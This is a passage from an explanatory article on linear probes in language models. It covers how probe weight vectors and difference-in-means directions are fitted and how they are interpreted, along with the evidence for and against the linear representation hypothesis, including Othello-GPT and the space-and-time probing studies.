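# Linear Probe Directions as Representations of Concepts in Language Models

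## How a linear probe turns a concept into a direction

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input. In a language model, a probe might separate French sentences from English ones, or true statements from false ones. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. The probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, and this list of weights is also a direction in the space of activations. Many researchers take that direction to be the model's representation of the concept, and treat an activation's position along it as the model's confidence that the concept is present. Others think the direction describes the classifier and its training examples, and may not correspond to anything in the workings of the model.

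### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector called its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a stack of layers then revises the vector at every token position. A layer has two parts: an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward sublayer, which works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that the vector after layer l is

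h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates at every position.

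The additive design explains why researchers look for directions rather than single coordinates. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, would therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no coordinate axis has a special status in the architecture. If the activations carry a concept along a line, that line may point in any direction, and a linear probe can search all of them.

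Addition also means that whatever one layer puts into the stream stays there until another layer cancels it, so a probe at layer 20 may succeed because of something layer 5 added. To avoid this, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) fits its probes to the difference h(l+1) − h(l), which removes much of what was already in the stream and leaves the one layer's contribution.

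### Fitting the probe

The researcher first chooses a layer and a token position. The last token is the usual choice because attention in these models runs only backwards, so only the last position has access to the entire input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an alternative probe that scores every token and takes the mean. Because the score is linear, this gives the same result as scoring the mean activation. To choose the layer, researchers often fit a probe at each one and keep the probe that separates the examples best. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, objects that this captures the peak of a process that extends over many layers and leaves out how the concept developed.

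Next, the researcher collects inputs that involve the concept, labeled 1, and inputs that do not, labeled 0. The researcher then runs the model on all of them and stores the activations. The sets can be small. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025), a study of an image-recognition network, trained each probe on 50 positive and 50 negative images and tested it on 100 of each.

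Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, then finds a weight vector w and a single number b, the bias. For an activation h these give the probe score

s = w·h + b,

where the dot product w·h multiplies each coordinate of h by its weight and sums the results. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1, and logistic regression treats the result as the probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability assigned to the correct label). A confident wrong answer costs a great deal under this loss, a confident right answer almost nothing. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that the problem is convex: there are no inferior local minima in which the fitting could get stuck.

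Many researchers standardise the activations before fitting the probe, as *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) does, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This does not harm the probe's accuracy, but the fitted weights then apply to the rescaled activations. To get the equivalent direction in the model's own activation space, one has to divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. Researchers who add the unconverted vector to the residual stream are adding a different direction from the one the probe uses.

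With a hundred examples and thousands of coordinates, some hyperplane nearly always splits the training set without error. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found one for each of the 148 concepts they tried. The loss then has no finite minimum. Once every example is on the correct side, multiplying w and b by ten makes every answer more confident and lowers the loss again, so the weights grow without limit. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore keep only the direction of w, w/|w|. Even the direction depends partly on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards one particular separating hyperplane, while Adam, a popular variant with adaptive step sizes, ends at markedly different ones. The common remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which restores a finite minimum but makes w depend partly on the penalty chosen.

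Because a probe can so easily separate its training set perfectly, only performance on held-out examples counts as evidence. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many inputs may fit even random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless. The split also has to keep related examples together. *Inside the Loop* (2026), which studies small transformers that follow a permutation from one element to the next, took five queries from each of 5,000 prompts and divided the data by prompt, 4,000 for fitting and 1,000 for testing, so that no permutation appeared in both sets. When a probe passes such a test, the concept is linearly decodable from the activations at that layer and position.

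### The geometry of the score

The probe predicts label 1 when σ(s) is above 0.5, which happens exactly when s is above 0. The activations for which s = 0 form the decision boundary. This boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three.

The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary. Any two points p and q on the boundary satisfy w·p + b = 0 and w·q + b = 0, and subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(p − q) = 0. A dot product of zero means a right angle, so w is perpendicular to the line through any two points on the boundary. The bias b cancels in the subtraction because changing it shifts the boundary along w without turning it.

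The same reasoning gives the distance of an activation from the boundary. Moving a distance d in the direction opposite to w lowers the score by d|w|, so an activation with a positive score s is s/|w| from the boundary. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and h = (3, 1), the score is 1.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.6. Since w has length 1, h is 1.6 units from the boundary, and the probability is σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83. Multiplying w and b by five leaves the boundary and the distance unchanged, but raises the score to 8 and the probability to 0.9997. The probability therefore depends on the length of w as well as on the distance from the boundary.

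The score can also be read as log-odds. If p = σ(s), then 1 − p = e^(−s)/(1 + e^(−s)), and dividing p by 1 − p gives p/(1 − p) = e^s. Taking logarithms gives s = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A score of 0 corresponds to even odds, a score of 2 to odds of about 7.4 to 1, and each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, stress that this interpretation comes with the sigmoid. The weighted sum by itself is just a real number, and passing it through σ and calling the result a probability is a choice to treat it as log-odds.

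A linear support vector machine also gives a direction. It places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side, and its weight vector, like that of logistic regression, is perpendicular to the boundary. If the data are linearly separable and there is no regularisation, gradient descent moves logistic regression towards this same boundary.

The difference in means needs no boundary and no optimisation. It is the average activation of the examples with the concept minus the average activation of those without it:

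d = mean(h | concept) − mean(h | no concept).

Some papers call the difference in means, d, the mass-mean direction. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compute one by feeding a small Llama model sequences of random numbers, some averaging 300 and others 700, and subtracting the mean activation of the first group from that of the second. They then steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its output. The classifier's direction, w, generally differs from d because only the classifier accounts for how activations vary within each group.

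### Origins of the method

Researchers were training classifiers on learned representations before anyone called these classifiers probes. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the practice in language processing to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from static word embeddings. Others soon did the same with sentence embeddings and the hidden states of translation systems. They used classifiers because these representations were hard to interpret. Performance on a large task showed that an embedding was useful, but a classifier for tense or part of speech might show what information it contained.

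The term "probe", and the habit of fitting one at every layer, owe most to Alain and Bengio, who worked on image classifiers. They compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 94 per cent after the first block to 31 per cent after the last. Alain and Bengio explained that a layer cannot add information about the picture, since it only transforms what it receives, but it can change the form of the information. A file of raw bytes may hold more information than the photograph of a lion that it encodes, but a person can recognise the lion only from the photograph. A linear probe measures how far a layer has arranged the activations so that a flat boundary can split them. Probe results call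 for caution, though, because passing images through the random layers of a simple, untrained digit-recognition network also cut the probe's error, from 8 to 2 per cent.

Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the categories that the network was trained to output. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user choose the concept. An analyst collects pictures of striped things, perhaps only a few dozen, and a set of random pictures, trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Kim and colleagues called this a concept activation vector. They were interested in the probe's weights themselves, which had previously been a by-product of measuring accuracy. For each picture of a zebra, they calculated whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activation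 moved a tiny step along the "striped" vector, and they reported the share of zebra pictures for which it would. Because a classifier trained to separate two random sets of pictures also produces a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept only the concepts whose effect was consistent.

### What "the others" are

A probe learns to distinguish examples with the concept from other examples, and the researcher chooses both sets. Both w and d depend on the negative examples as much as on the positive ones, so "French against English" and "French against everything else" give different vectors.

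A paper could label different vectors "French" depending on which texts it compares French with. Suppose activations have two coordinates, where the first tends to be high for French and the second tends to be high for any text in the Latin alphabet. French texts have a mean activation of (3, 1), English texts (1, 1) and Chinese texts (1, −3). French minus English is (2, 0), because both use the Latin alphabet and the second coordinate cancels. If the comparison texts are half English and half Chinese, their mean is (1, −1) and the difference is (2, 2). This vector is 45 degrees from the first, and half of it reflects the alphabet. With nine English texts for every Chinese one, the comparison mean is (1, 0.6) and the difference is (2, 0.4), most of the way back to the English contrast.

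Kim and colleagues found the same effect in image networks. Vectors for related concepts such as brown hair and black hair, each trained against random pictures, are often far from perpendicular, presumably because both include whatever distinguishes hair from a random picture. For finer distinctions they recommend "relative vectors", which use a rival concept as the negative set, or several rivals pooled, such as stripes against dots and meshes together. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, used the broad contrast for their "snake" probe, training it on pictures of snakes against an equal number of random pictures without snakes. Training it on snakes against lizards would very likely have produced a different direction.

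The difference in means allows the same choice of comparison group. Henry describes 2026 work by Sofroniew and colleagues on 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged the activations over stories about each emotion and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. This removes anything that all 171 emotions have in common, such as whatever may distinguish emotional stories from unemotional text. The resulting "fear" vector represents fear as opposed to the average emotion, so it may not be good at separating fearful text from unemotional text.

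### One-versus-rest and softmax probes

Two designs are common when there are more than two concepts. One-versus-rest probing trains a separate yes-or-no probe for each concept. For example, one probe distinguishes French from all the other languages in the training set, and another does the same for English. Each probe has its own weight vector and bias and produces its probability independently, so the probabilities for a given text may add up to more or less than one.

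A softmax probe fits all K classes together. Each class has a row of weights w_k, which gives a number z_k = w_k·h + b_k, usually called a logit, and the probability of class k is

e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

*Softmax regression*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, explains that a large weight on a coordinate does not necessarily favour a class, since another class may have a larger weight on the same coordinate. With only two classes, and ignoring the biases, the softmax formula for the first class reduces to σ((w_1 − w_2)·h). Ordinary logistic regression fits the difference w_1 − w_2 directly as a single vector w.

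The rows of a softmax probe have no fixed position, because adding the same vector to every row leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. For example, if three classes have the rows (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2), with no biases, and the activation is h = (1, 0.5), adding (5, 5) to every row raises each class's score by 7.5, so the probabilities stay the same.

| Class | Row | Logit | Probability | Row + (5, 5) | Logit | Probability |
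|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.73 | (7, 5) | 9.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.27 | (5, 7) | 8.5 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (−2, −2) | −3 | 0.005 | (3, 3) | 4.5 | 0.005 |

Every logit has gone up by 7.5, the dot product of (5, 5) and h. The factor e^7.5 appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The same happens for any other activation and any other shift, so the two sets of rows define the same classifier. But their directions are very different. The third row now points the opposite way. Rows 1 and 2 were perpendicular, with a cosine similarity (the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way) of 0, and after the shift their cosine similarity is 0.95. A researcher who read the rows as concept directions would report that classes 1 and 2 are unrelated if they used the first set, but nearly the same if they used the second.

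Only differences between rows have meaning. Row 1 minus row 2 is (2, −2) before and after the shift. Its dot product with h is 1, which is the log-odds of class 1 against class 2, so class 1 is e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as probable as class 2. A single logit is not a log-odds, despite its name. *Softmax is on the log, not the logit scale* (2024), a blog post about the statistics software Stan, points out that these logits are unnormalised log probabilities. In the example, class 1 has a logit of 2. If that were its log-odds, its probability would be 0.88, but its log-odds against the other two classes together is 0.98.

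In practice, the fitting procedure determines the shift. If it includes a penalty on the squared weights, the equivalent solution with the smallest penalty is the one whose rows sum to zero, like the first set in the table. Each row is then a contrast between its own class and the average of all the classes. This convention is sensible, but it comes from the penalty, not from the language model, and it matters whenever someone compares the rows with each other. For example, Sarfati and colleagues fitted a softmax probe to predict the average of a number sequence and found that the rows for neighbouring averages have similar directions. Adding the same vector to every row would alter all those cosine similarities without changing the probe's accuracy, so the comparison depends on a convention for choosing the shift.

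One-versus-rest probes avoid this ambiguity because σ(w·h + b) depends on w itself, not on its difference from another vector. But w still depends on which examples make up "the rest" in the training data. Changing the set of other languages, or their proportions, can change the direction of the vector for French.

### From weights to a claim about the model

Fitting a probe uses no information about what the model does with its activations, so drawing conclusions about the model from the probe's weights requires further assumptions. Konz and colleagues are unusually explicit about theirs. They take a probe's good separation of the examples as evidence that the network has learned the concept, and they take the probe's normal vector to point in the concept's direction, "up to a sign".

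The first part of that inference assumes that the probe succeeded because of the concept and not because of something that happens to accompany it in the examples. The second part assumes that there is one direction to find, which is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. It also assumes that activations shift along the vector perpendicular to the best boundary when the concept changes and all else stays fixed. Sarfati and colleagues dispute this last assumption because, in their experiments, how the model encodes a quantity differs from how a probe can read it out.

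Claims about the model's behaviour need more evidence. Belinkov observes that the probe is trained separately from the model, without regard to the task the model was built for. Finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Anyone who applies the probe to new kinds of text also assumes that the contrast between the original positive and negative examples is still the relevant one. Anyone who reads σ(s) as the model's confidence assumes that the log-odds s is a property of the model, although logistic regression fitted it to the researcher's labels and the length of w depends on the regularisation.

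## The view that the direction is the model's own representation

Many researchers accept those assumptions because of a pattern that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found in word embeddings in 2013. They had trained recurrent neural networks, a design older than the transformer, to predict text. In the resulting embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point close to the vector for "queen". The step from "king" to "queen" was therefore nearly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman". Nobody had labelled any word as male or female, so the networks must have learned the shared step by learning to predict text.

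The pattern held for some analogies but not others. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

### From word analogies to a hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generalised the pattern into a claim about neural networks of all kinds. On their account an activation is a sum,

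h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + …,

where each W_i is a fixed vector belonging to one concept (they call it a feature) and x_i is the strength with which the concept is present. The concepts themselves can be complicated functions of the input. A network may need many layers to work out that a sentence is sarcastic. Only the last step, from the strengths to the activation, has to be linear.

This picture explains why a probe might find the model's own representation of a concept. Suppose the vectors W_i all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Then W_1·h = x_1, because every other term in the sum drops out, so a probe with weight vector W_1 measures exactly how strongly the first concept is present. The difference in means also points along W_1 if the other concepts are equally common in the positive and negative examples, because their contributions then cancel. In this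 ideal case, the weight vector, the difference in means and the concept direction all point the same way, and the probe score is a quantity that the network itself has computed.

Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that the hypothesis does not specify how many concepts networks represent as directions, and he distinguished two versions. In the strong form, networks use directions to represent all their concepts, and in the weak form, some of them. The strong form, which a single counterexample would refute, is probably false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers and transformers that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Most people who defend the hypothesis today take a position between the two forms and hold that networks usually represent concepts as directions, with some exceptions.

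### Why training might produce directions

A transformer can use a concept more easily if the concept lies along a line, because most of the transformer's arithmetic consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. A neuron in a feed-forward sublayer takes the dot product of its input weights with the activation, adds a bias, and applies a non-linear function. Up to that last function, this is the same calculation as a probe score. A neuron can therefore detect a linearly decodable concept in one step, whereas decoding a concept in some other format would take a further layer. The neuron then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron responds, so a neuron that detects a concept also represents it along a line.

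Elhage and colleagues also argue that once a later layer has learned to use a direction, it can use it the same way for every input in which that direction appears, including combinations that never occurred in training. They acknowledge that a network with several layers can build non-linear representations and read them back, and they call their claim that such representations are generally inefficient an "intuition".

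At the output the argument is exact. The model assigns each token y in its vocabulary an unembedding vector u_y, and the logit of that token is the dot product h·u_y, where h is the activation after the last layer. As in a softmax probe, subtracting one logit from another gives the log-odds between the two tokens:

log(P(king)/P(queen)) = h·(u_king − u_queen).

The left-hand side is the model's log-odds, and the right-hand side is the score of a linear probe with no bias. So at the last layer, every pair of tokens has a linear probe that requires no training.

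Gender is a direction only if u_king − u_queen is parallel to u_man − u_woman and to the difference for every other such pair, and the formula does not require this. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to explain why training would make these differences parallel. They model language using a list of yes-or-no concepts. Each token has a yes or no for every concept, so "king" is royal and male. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines some of the concepts and leaves others open.

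Their first result concerns contexts that leave gender open. If the odds of male against female are the same in all these contexts, regardless of the other concepts, then h·(u_king − u_queen) equals h·(u_man − u_woman) for every such context h. Two vectors with the same dot product with every member of a set are identical within the space the set spans, so all the gender differences are parallel within that space. This condition is strict, and real text doesn't meet it, because the odds of male against female are different for nurses and for generals.

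Jiang and colleagues' second argument doesn't need this condition. It relies on contexts that determine the concept's value, after which the wrong token should have a probability of almost zero. A softmax probability approaches but never reaches zero as the gap between the logits widens, so training keeps lengthening u_king − u_queen to separate the contexts that require a male word from those that require a female one. The same happens when a probe is fitted to perfectly separable data, where gradient descent turns the weight vector towards the direction that separates the classes with the widest margin. Since the same contexts act on every male–female pair, all the differences turn towards the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between them tends to 1 when the context vectors stay fixed. The proof extends to training the context and token vectors together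 if they start out perpendicular and equally long, and the differences between contexts then align with the differences between tokens.

The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, but simulations of the wider problem agree with it. Jiang and colleagues trained small models on artificial data with three to seven concepts, and the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97 in every case. They also tested Llama 2, an open-weights language model from Meta. They ran the same sentences in French and Spanish through the model, averaged the differences between the activations, and compared the result with 27 directions that other researchers had computed from pairs of tokens. The average difference was most similar to the related language directions, but the similarity was much lower than in the simulations. Some of that gap is unsurprising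 because words in natural language seldom differ in exactly one concept.

### More concepts than dimensions

At most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a model of general text presumably needs far more concepts than that. Many more directions fit if they only have to be almost perpendicular, because the number that are perpendicular within some small tolerance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 above or below zero. When a network uses such overlapping directions to store more concepts than it has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues call it superposition.

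"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that a very small network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The input is a list of five numbers, each the strength of one concept. A matrix compresses the five numbers into two, and its transpose expands them back to five. The network then adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. It is trained to reproduce its input, with more weight on some concepts than on others. When all five concepts are usually present, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the rest. When each concept is absent 80 per cent of the time, it represents four, using two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

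The pentagon shows how superposition works and how it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. If only concept 1 is present, with strength 1, the dot products are 1 for concept 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 leaves only concept 1 with a positive value. But if concepts 1 and 3 are both present, on either side of concept 2, the dot product for the absent concept 2 is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, while those for concepts 1 and 3 are only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. With the same bias, only concept 2 has a positive value, so the network's output is wrong. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are rare enough that such combinations seldom occur.

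Later work on the same kind of network examines which concepts get a direction. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), where all concepts are equally important, the directions can stay perpendicular if the network represents no more concepts than it has dimensions. If it represents more, the directions have to overlap, and at first the network still leaves some concepts out. In the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent concepts tend to have longer vectors. The lengths cluster around 0 and 1, so a network mostly either represents a concept or leaves it out.

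Superposition removes the objection that there are too many concepts for each to have a direction. But it also means that a probe whose weight vector lies exactly along W_1 responds slightly to every concept whose direction is not quite perpendicular to W_1. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they saw in toy networks carries over to real ones.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known test on a trained transformer uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only to continue lists of moves such as "A4" with a legal move. They did not give it the board or the rules, but working out which moves are legal requires knowing the position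 and colour of the discs. They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, did this well, while linear probes did it badly. The model therefore seemed to represent the board, but not linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model, with eight layers and 512 coordinates, and changed only the labels. They labelled the disc on each square by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games.

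| Probe | Accuracy at the first of eight depths | At the fifth | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

Even the black-and-white probe's best result was unimpressive, since guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is already 61.8 per cent accurate. A linear probe on a transformer with random weights was at most 37 per cent accurate, so the third probe's success depends on what the model learned in training.

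Relabelling matters because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. If the activation carries m and t along two directions, a linear probe can only compute am + bt + c. This score is a + b + c or −a − b + c for a black disc, and a − b + c or −a + b + c for a white one. Both pairs average to c, so no choice of a, b and c can make the score positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. A non-linear probe can multiply m by t to recover the disc's colour, and a linear probe for "mine" needs only m.

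Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. They chose a square, added the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. Using the vector to switch a disc from one player to the other reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10. Li and colleagues' original method, which repeatedly adjusted the activation by gradient descent through a non-linear probe, left 0.12. Using the vector to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Adding a single vector therefore has almost the same effect on the model's moves as changing the board.

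Some attention heads also fit this reading, because they attend only to one player's moves, as a calculation in terms of "mine" and "yours" requires. Yet the model's representation of the board does not explain everything the model does. From about the thirtieth move, the model often finds the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes get the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules suffice once the board is nearly full. Editing the represented board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the model may be running more than one procedure at once.

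The result is strong evidence that probe directions can be the model's own representations, but it also shows that a probe's success depends on the labels the researcher chooses. The same network's representation of the board appeared non-linear with one set of labels and almost perfectly linear with another. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions". The game is symmetrical between the players, and the model's task never requires it to name a colour, even though black and white seem the natural description to a spectator. Their other example is a hypothetical network that computes gravity using a neuron proportional to the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher probed for the wrong concept.

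### Maps and dates in Llama 2

Othello involves a small, known set of facts. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for similar representations in language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the Llama 2 models tens of thousands of inputs, including headlines and the names of cities, landmarks, historical figures and songs, and saved the activation at the last token of each. They then fitted linear probes that predict numbers instead of classes: latitude and longitude for places, and a date for the rest.

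For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, a linear probe explained 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of held-out places around the world and 88 per cent of the variation in the release dates of songs, films and books. Non-linear probes explained 93 and 88 per cent. This small gap is the main evidence for linearity here, because the more flexible probes would have done clearly better if the representation were curved. It does not rule out curvature, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curved shapes to two of the same datasets. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Accuracy was much lower for places within New York City, at 36 per cent, probably because few of them appear often in text.

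Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could produce such a map even if the model had none. Suppose the model does not represent latitude and stores only which country a place is in, along nearly perpendicular directions v_1, v_2, v_3 and so on. A probe can then learn the weight vector L_1 v_1 + L_2 v_2 + L_3 v_3 + …, where L_k is the latitude of country k. This vector gives every place the latitude of its country, and the predictions look good because most places are near the middle of their country compared with the size of the world. But the probe would have learned the latitudes from its training labels rather than found them in the model.

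To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data, then used the probe to locate places in that country. If the model stored only each place's country, the probe would have no information about the missing one. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The predicted locations were correct relative to one another but often in the wrong part of the map. For New York's boroughs, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark count this as weak evidence for a real map and concede that a hierarchy of regions, none of them matching national borders, could produce the same pattern.

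Better evidence comes from the model's own weights. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some whose individual activations vary with a place's location or a work's release date. Those neurons formed without any labels for place or date, so the direction cannot be purely a product of the probe's training.

### Common facts and rare facts

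In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied when linear representations appear for factual relations such as "the capital of" or "plays the instrument". For "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at the subject, in a middle layer, and o the last activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". They tested whether one matrix W and one vector b give o ≈ Ws + b for every musician. They estimated W and b from eight examples per relation by measuring how the model's output responds to small changes in s.

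Merullo and colleagues scored a map by using it to change the model's answer. For example, the map gives a change to the activation for Miles Davis that should make the model predict "guitar" instead. The score is the proportion of such edits that work, and they treat an average above 0.9 as nearly perfect linearity. They tested the OLMo models, whose training text is public, and counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same stretch of text, across about two trillion tokens.

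The quality of a relation's linear map had a correlation of 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object alone. In OLMo-7B, relations passed the 0.9 mark once their subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. GPT-J, an older model of similar size, needed about 2,000 co-occurrences, and the smaller OLMo-1B about 4,000. It made no difference whether a relation reached that count early or late in training. Merullo and colleagues could also use the quality of the linear maps to estimate how often an object appeared in the training text. About 70 per cent of these estimates were within a factor of ten.

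OLMo-7B names a star's constellation correctly in 84 per cent of cases when given a few examples in the prompt, but only 44 per cent of edits through the linear map succeed. Stars and their constellations occur together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The model evidently has the facts in some form that a single linear map captures poorly, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how it retrieves them. This agrees with the toy networks, in which frequent concepts get better representations, but it counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. The evidence is only correlational, since nobody retrained a model with the frequencies changed. Also, a linear map between subjects and objects is a whole matrix, so its success supports linear structure in general but is weaker evidence that one weight vector represents one concept.

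### What would count against the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues accept most of these findings but question what the findings are about. They counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method, such as a probe or a steering vector, without testing it. It therefore matters what the hypothesis rules out, and its weak form, that some concepts are directions, rules out almost nothing. One good example makes the weak form true, and Othello-GPT provides one. No counterexample can then refute it, because one can always reply that the concept was not among the "some". Researchers can also redefine the concept, as they did to preserve the linear account of Othello-GPT, which makes refutation even harder. Success in one case is also weak evidence about the next. A direction for grammatical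 gender does not imply a direction for gender bias, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

Their other objection is that the theory and the evidence concern different layers. Jiang and colleagues' theorems describe the activation just before the unembedding, because the step from log-odds to directions requires the logits to be linear in that activation. The same restriction applies to the work of Kiho Park and colleagues, who unite several senses of the hypothesis by choosing a special inner product. These results therefore guarantee nothing about probes around the middle of the network, where experiments usually find the clearest directions. In one study of six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Several of the reported non-linear representations, by contrast, come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues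 regard this as an open problem. The argument from matrix multiplication does apply to the middle layers, since later layers have to use the output of earlier ones, but it shows only that directions would be convenient there.

To make the hypothesis testable, Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should name the model, the layer and position, the concept with its labels, and the data on which the claim should hold. It should also say which of two questions it answers. The first, formation, is whether the concept is linearly decodable. It counts as decodable if, for some matrix W and vector b, the average loss of Wh + b against the labels is at most a tolerance ε fixed in advance, where h is the activation. If the loss counts mistakes, this means that a linear probe's error rate is at most ε. The second question, use, is whether the model relies on that representation. Answering it requires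 an intervention, in which one changes the activation in a specified way and checks whether the output changes as it should.

The repair allows the two claims about Othello-GPT to be tested separately. With a tolerance of 5 per cent and the activations at the fifth depth, "mine or yours" passes the test of formation with an error of 1 per cent, and "black or white" fails it with an error of 25 per cent. The edits to the board then show whether the model uses the representation that passed. The questions of formation and use can also have different answers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes smaller versions of Othello-GPT, including one with a single layer. Linear probes recover the board from the single-layer model too, and it plays legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, but changing the board along the probe's directions does not change its moves accordingly.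 A four-layer version responds to such edits much as the full model does.

Stated this precisely, the hypothesis is no longer general, because each claim covers one concept at one place in one model. It doesn't explain which concepts get a direction, a theory towards which Merullo and colleagues took a first step. Henry's measurements suggest that many separate claims would be needed, since in 35 models the separation between examples with and without a concept often peaked at several depths. The test of formation is also weaker than its name suggests, because it requires only that some W and b exist that predict the labels. If many different weight vectors do so within the tolerance, all of them pass, including those whose accuracy comes partly from something other than the concept.

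## The view that the weight vector only reads the concept

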